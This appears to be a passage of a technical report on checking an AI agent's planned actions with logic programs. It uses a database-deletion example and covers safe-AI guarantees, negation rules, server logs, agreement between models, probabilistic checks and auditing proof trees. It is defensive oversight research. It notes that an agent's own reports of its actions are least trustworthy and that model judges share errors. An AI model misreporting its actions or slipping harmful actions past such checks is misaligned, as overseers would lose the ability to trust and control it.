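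Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, grants in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. She calls this a sound overapproximation, because the model allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps for more. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer mode if they differ. She adds that every approach to safety depends on assumptions, and that this one at least states them openly.

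Overapproximation also blocks some harmless actions. Ammann suggests screening DNA by checking whether any protein it codes for could help a virus enter human cells, but acknowledges that this would also block some useful gene therapies. A cautious office program would likewise have to assume that a service may read a database until it has evidence that the service does not. The program would then reject many harmless deletions, but overlooking a page in the billing manual could no longer lead it to justify a harmful one.

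A critic commenting on Ammann's post finds it inconsistent to plan for monitoring if one believes in the guarantee. This objection is weak, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can reveal when it is wrong. The critic also calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. That objection is stronger when the agent can act more widely. Ammann herself thinks the approach best suits areas that people understand well, such as electrical grids, and is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify what is safe. The office falls somewhere in between, because its databases and services form a short list, but a language model has to fill in that list from ordinary prose.

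A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes a related difficulty. Programmers can prove that their own code never writes outside its assigned memory, but it is harder to prove that a series of innocent-looking requests will not trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because the proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world could come to harm.

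Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, responds to such objections by narrowing what the proof has to show. He wants a biosafety board to list the permitted DNA sequences, rather than have the machine that makes DNA work out which are safe. The proof would show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list. An office could likewise list the databases that the agent may delete. The proof would then depend on whether the person who wrote the list knew that billing reads `db_old`, rather than on what a language model found in the billing manual.

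## How can the extracted facts be checked or made safer to rely on?

The harmful deletion passed the check because the rule treats a missing `reads` fact as permission. The office can change the rule so that missing information blocks a deletion. It can also test the facts against the real system, further extractions, or what people know about the services.

### Requiring evidence for the dangerous condition

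The plan check permits a deletion if `not in_use(D)` holds. A stricter version uses classical negation, so the program needs support for the statement that no service uses the database:

```
allowed(delete(D), Past) :- holds(archived(D), Past), -in_use(D).

-in_use(D) :- database(D), services_complete, not unchecked(D).
unchecked(D) :- service(S), not -reads(S, D).
```

The last rule marks a database as unchecked if, for at least one service, the program lacks evidence that the service does not read it. An administrator supplies the fact `services_complete` after confirming that the program lists every service.

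With the four extracted facts, the agent's plan now fails because the program contains neither `services_complete` nor any evidence that billing does not read `db_old`. Overlooking a page in the billing manual therefore leads to a refusal. If the rules are right, a bad plan can pass only if the program contains a false statement, such as `-reads(billing, db_old)` or a premature `services_complete`. That statement appears as a leaf in the proof tree, where a reader can challenge it.

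The closed-world rule from the first section would undo this protection, because it derives `-reads(S, D)` when the `reads` fact is missing. A language model would also undo it if it wrote `-reads(billing, db_old)` just because the manual does not mention the database. The office therefore has to remove the closed-world rule and accept negative statements only from sources that can establish them.

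With 50 services and 20 databases, this requires evidence for up to 1,000 pairs, and one gap is enough to block a harmless deletion. The earlier rule `-in_use(D) :- access_closed(D).` needs only one fact per database. Administrators could close `db_old` to everyone, wait a few weeks for complaints, and then let the agent delete it. Closing it would still break billing, but someone could reopen the database within minutes.

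### Looking at the real system

The server that runs `db_old` knows more about its use than the company's documents do. Suppose a tool reads the server's log and produces facts of the form `idle(D, From, To)`, meaning that nobody connected to D between two days. The days are whole numbers:

```
-in_use(D) :-
    idle(D, From, To), To #>= From + 400,
    today(T), T #=< To + 1.
```

The rule requires at least 400 days without connections, long enough to include a yearly job, and a log that runs up to yesterday. It can catch outdated facts, services missing from the list, and database use by accountants who connect from their spreadsheets. In the example, billing's connections would appear in the log and block the deletion.

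The log records a connection when the agent copies `db_old` to the archive, so the tool has to ignore the agent's own connections. A service may also start using the database after the check but before the deletion, which is a reason to check as late as possible.

In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested a system called CGAP that checks observed conditions before acting. It compiles the descriptions of an agent's tools into a planning model, and a conventional planner puts the tool calls in order. A language model interprets the user's request and chooses the inputs. Some tool calls work only under certain conditions. For example, an agent can send a text message only if the phone's cellular service is on, so CGAP checks this before sending the message.

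On tasks of this kind, a plain agent using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 62.8 out of 100, compared with 98.4 for CGAP. Adding the same rules to the plain agent's prompt as notes raised its score to only 79.6. The planner and the checks worked together, so the results do not show how much the observations contributed by themselves. The researchers had to write the rules about device conditions by hand.

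### A source for every leaf

In CGAP, the language model must cite a source for each argument and never writes the value itself. The source is either a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier tool's response, and a fixed function copies or converts the value. If a user asks about the weather in Nice, the coordinates in the forecast call must come from a source such as an earlier city lookup.

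CGAP scored 5.1 to 28.9 points higher than a plain agent in all 15 comparisons across three language models and four benchmarks. Removing the source requirement lowered its scores with gpt-oss-20b by 3.6 to 5.4 points. CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent with that model.

Shrestha and colleagues prove that every argument comes from a cited source or a configured default, and that every call's preconditions hold in the state that CGAP tracks. They do not prove that the source is right. For example, a call to delete `db_old` could cite a genuine sentence about the branch office's database of the same name. Another language model checks whether the result matches the request, but only after the call, so it cannot prevent a wrong deletion.

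The same idea can apply to the leaves of a tree. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes records that the running software produced, records that a model or person inferred afterwards, and records in which the agent reported its own behaviour. An entry in the server log belongs to the first group and a fact extracted from the billing manual to the second. The agent's statement that it has made an archive copy belongs to the third and deserves the least trust.

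Sources can also go out of date. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, discuss quality control in drug manufacturing, where a record has to show which document a fact came from and whether a newer version has replaced that document. They also want controls on which agents may change which facts.

`not reads(billing, db_old)` rests on the absence of a fact, so it has no source to cite. Instead, the office can attach a record of the search that lists the documents the model read, the date, and the question it was asked. An administrator could then see whether the billing manual was on the list, but not whether the model overlooked a page.

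### Narrower questions

A language model that has to decide what `reads` means may leave out indirect uses. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compiles a written policy into narrow questions and ordinary code that combines the answers. Each question has its own definitions and exceptions. One question for the office could be whether a service needs data from a database, directly or through an exported file.

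The SCOPE compiler starts with the whole policy as a single question. Strong models then look for cases where the program and the policy might give different results. A "teacher" model labels these cases using the full policy, and the compiler revises the program. A small model answers the finished questions.

On four tasks, GPT-5.4 nano scored between 0.78 and 0.87 with the compiled programs, where 1 is perfect, and between 0.38 and 0.60 when it received the policy as a single prompt. The answers also became more stable. In one task, the researchers ran each model five times. Working from the full policy, GPT-5.5 gave inconsistent answers on 37% of the examples and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Two open-weight models running a compiled program did so on 5% to 7%.

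However, an answer can be consistent and still be wrong, and SCOPE offers no formal guarantee. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on how the teacher interprets the policy. Compilation requires human-labelled examples and up to eight rounds of work by strong models, although the finished program takes little compute to run.

### Extracting the facts several times

Repeated extraction can expose random mistakes and unclear text. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies it to requirements for medical devices and finds that differences between independent translations reveal hidden ambiguity.

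The comparison has to cover the facts and rules themselves. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which a translation changes "greater than" to "less than", but the solver returns the same verdict for both versions. Similarly, two extractions for the office could both permit the deletion but contain different facts about what billing reads.

Amazon Web Services sells a system of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

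1. Language models translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct.
2. Three language models separately translate the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver checks whether the three translations agree in meaning. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver approves the answer only if its conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.

The last step treats missing information much as the rewritten database rule does. If the premises do not establish whether a relevant condition holds, the conclusion does not follow and ARc does not approve the answer.

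The team tested ARc on 563 answers, three times each, using policy rules that nobody had corrected. The table also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging the answers without a solver:

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of approvals | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 16.9% |
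| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 | 8.0% | 35.4% |

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4% for the first row, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would therefore score 100%. For an office about to delete a database, the share of approvals that are wrong matters more, and it is about one in 18. Requiring agreement reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but mainly because the system approved far fewer answers overall.

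The logical guarantee covers only the step from the translated premises and policy to the conclusion. The 99.4% was measured on one set of examples and is weak evidence about policies of a different kind. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

Having human experts correct the rules helped more. In a test with 62 questions about an airline's refund policy, their corrections reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44. The corrections took several hours, and the experts had used some of the test questions while making them.

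For the office, if any extraction finds that a service reads `db_old`, the program should include that fact until someone has checked it. A fact that permits an action, such as the existence of an archive copy, should be included only if every extraction supports it. This policy would be better than a simple majority vote because one accurate extraction could stop a bad plan, although it would also block more harmless plans.

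### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A second extraction helps less if it misses the same facts as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

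Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model used to judge another therefore tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how many independent forecasters a group of similar models is worth. For *n* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

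```
n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

Ten copies of one model, with a correlation of 0.679, are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they reached 67.6% accuracy, slightly less than the 70.2% of a single copy.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such measurements depend on the baseline. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. This is a fair criticism of claims about why models agree, but it does not make agreement more useful to the office, because shared errors mislead the office whatever their cause.

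In the earlier example with 50 services, a second, independent search cut the risk of an overlooked reader from 4.9% to 0.5%. If the second search misses half of the readers that the first one missed, the risk falls only to about 2.5%. A server log is likely to help more than another model searching the same documents, because a log and a model miss readers for different reasons.

### Probabilities and sets of answers

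A probabilistic logic program attaches a probability to each uncertain fact. In the notation of ProbLog, a system of this kind, two possible readers could look like this:

```
0.001::reads(billing, db_old).
0.001::reads(reports, db_old).
```

The system considers every combination of true and false facts and adds up the probabilities of the combinations where the query succeeds. If the two facts are independent, `db_old` is unused with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. With 50 such services, the result is about 0.95. The office could require a higher probability for a permanent deletion than for a move.

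This method shows how uncertain the result is, but someone has to supply realistic probabilities and model any dependence between the facts. A fact that nobody lists still has a probability of zero, so the method does not reveal an unknown service. Computation can also be slow, because 50 uncertain facts have 2^50 combinations, although solvers can often avoid going through them one by one. Rombach and colleagues mention ShieldAgent, which turns safety policies into probabilistic rules and checks agents' actions against them.

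Conformal prediction instead identifies when a model's answer is too uncertain to use. Suppose the office has 99 questions with known answers and records the model's confidence score for each correct answer. To aim for 95% reliability, it uses the fifth-lowest score as a cutoff. For a new question, it keeps every possible answer that scores at or above the cutoff. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the answers it keeps will include the correct one at least 95% of the time.

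If the set for "Does billing read `db_old`?" contains both "yes" and "no", the agent asks a person. According to Rombach and colleagues, Ren and colleagues used this method in a 2023 study with robots, which asked for help whenever the set did not contain exactly one option.

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so it can hold even if the method misses every case of a rare but dangerous answer. If only 1% of services read a given database, a method that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time but misses every service that reads it. The office would have to set a separate cutoff using services known to read the database. It would need at least 19 of them for a 95% guarantee, and the method could still miss one such service in 20.

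### Asking a person

The program can produce its own list of questions for people:

```
unknown(S, D) :- service(S), not reads(S, D), not -reads(S, D).
```

With the original facts, the query `?- unknown(S, db_old).` returns billing, then reports. The agent can ask each team about the database and add each answer as a fact with a name and date. This method finds gaps only for services on the list, and a team may not know about an old script that still uses the database.

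*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) includes such gaps in a general record of an agent's decisions. An agent may not make a lasting change without a record that contains a verdict, and an incomplete or unreadable record never counts as approval. One possible verdict is "defer", which must name the missing evidence.

In one example, a flood rescue, a model predicts that a boat has a 0.92 chance of success through a northern channel, but the conditions are unlike those the model covers. The record marks the decision as deferred and includes a request to inspect the channel. A drone finds debris, so the controller rejects the northern route and sends the boat another way.

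The numbers in the example are invented, and Chang and Chang leave experiments to future work. They also state that TRACE checks whether a record's fields are consistent, not whether they are true. A false entry about an archive copy could therefore pass every check.

People's time is the main constraint, so the office needs to choose which decisions they review. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, describe a system for insurance claims in which experts correct the logical version of a contract once. A small language model then extracts the facts of each claim, and a theorem prover returns its decision along with the statements it used. An insurer can require human review whenever the proof uses a particular predicate.

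With corrected rules, the system beat the larger model Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than ten percentage points. This result supports spending experts' time on rules that apply to many cases. The office could do the same, and individually review only the proofs that use `-in_use`.

### Do readers notice false premises?

No published study appears to have tested whether people catch false or missing facts in s(CASP) trees. Arias and colleagues evaluated their trees on applications and on how much computation they required. In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022), users can inspect a similar kind of proof and correct the beliefs behind it. When one user pointed out that pennies are made of copper, the system's next proof stated its false belief that magnets attract copper, so the user could see the error.

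The nearest evidence on detection comes from Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed 800 people an image, a short scenario and a model's written reasoning about whether an action was morally acceptable. Each person saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained an error:

| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
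| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

People who agreed with the model's judgment also tended to trust it, even when its reasoning was flawed. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors. Like people, vision-language models detected omissions much less reliably than the other errors, so using another model for the review may not help.

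Unlike a paragraph of moral reasoning, an s(CASP) tree has explicit lines about missing facts, which might draw attention to them. But the participants could see the image and scenario, whereas an administrator may see only the tree. A direct test could follow *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), which compares formats using 450 mathematical explanations with planted errors and 50 correct ones. For s(CASP), the planted errors should include missing facts.

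### How to audit a tree

An administrator can start by displaying the negated conditions and using wording such as "the program has no record", which does not sound more certain than the proof. The next step is to sort the leaves by origin. For the original database plan, the list looks like this, with the absences first because they are the easiest to overlook and can let a bad plan through:

| Origin | Leaves | How to check them |
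|---|---|---|
| Absence of a fact | `not reads(billing, db_old)`, `not reads(reports, db_old)`, `not service(S)` | Look at the server log, ask both teams, and compare the services with a complete list. |
| Extraction by a language model | `database(db_old)`, `service(billing)`, `service(reports)` | Read the cited passages and check their dates. |
| Action rules | The effects of copying and deleting | Test whether the archive copy opens, and ask the author of the rules what else a deletion affects. |

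The administrator can then change doubtful facts in a copy of the program and run the plan check again. This shows which errors would matter:

| Change to the program | Result |
|---|---|
| Add `reads(billing, db_old)`. | The plan fails. |
| Add `reads(reports, db_old)`. | The plan fails. |
| Remove `service(billing)`. | The plan passes. |
| Remove `database(db_old)`. | The plan fails. |
| Add `service(payroll)`. | The plan passes. |
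| Add `service(payroll)` and `reads(payroll, db_old)`. | The plan fails. |

The first two results show what to ask the billing and reports teams. The last two show why changing one fact at a time is not enough, since an unknown service matters only if it also reads the database. Testing every pair of changes takes more runs, but a tree with eight leaves has only 28 pairs. Those pairs don't include the payroll case, because payroll does not appear in the tree, so the administrator has to think of it when reading the line `not service(S)`.
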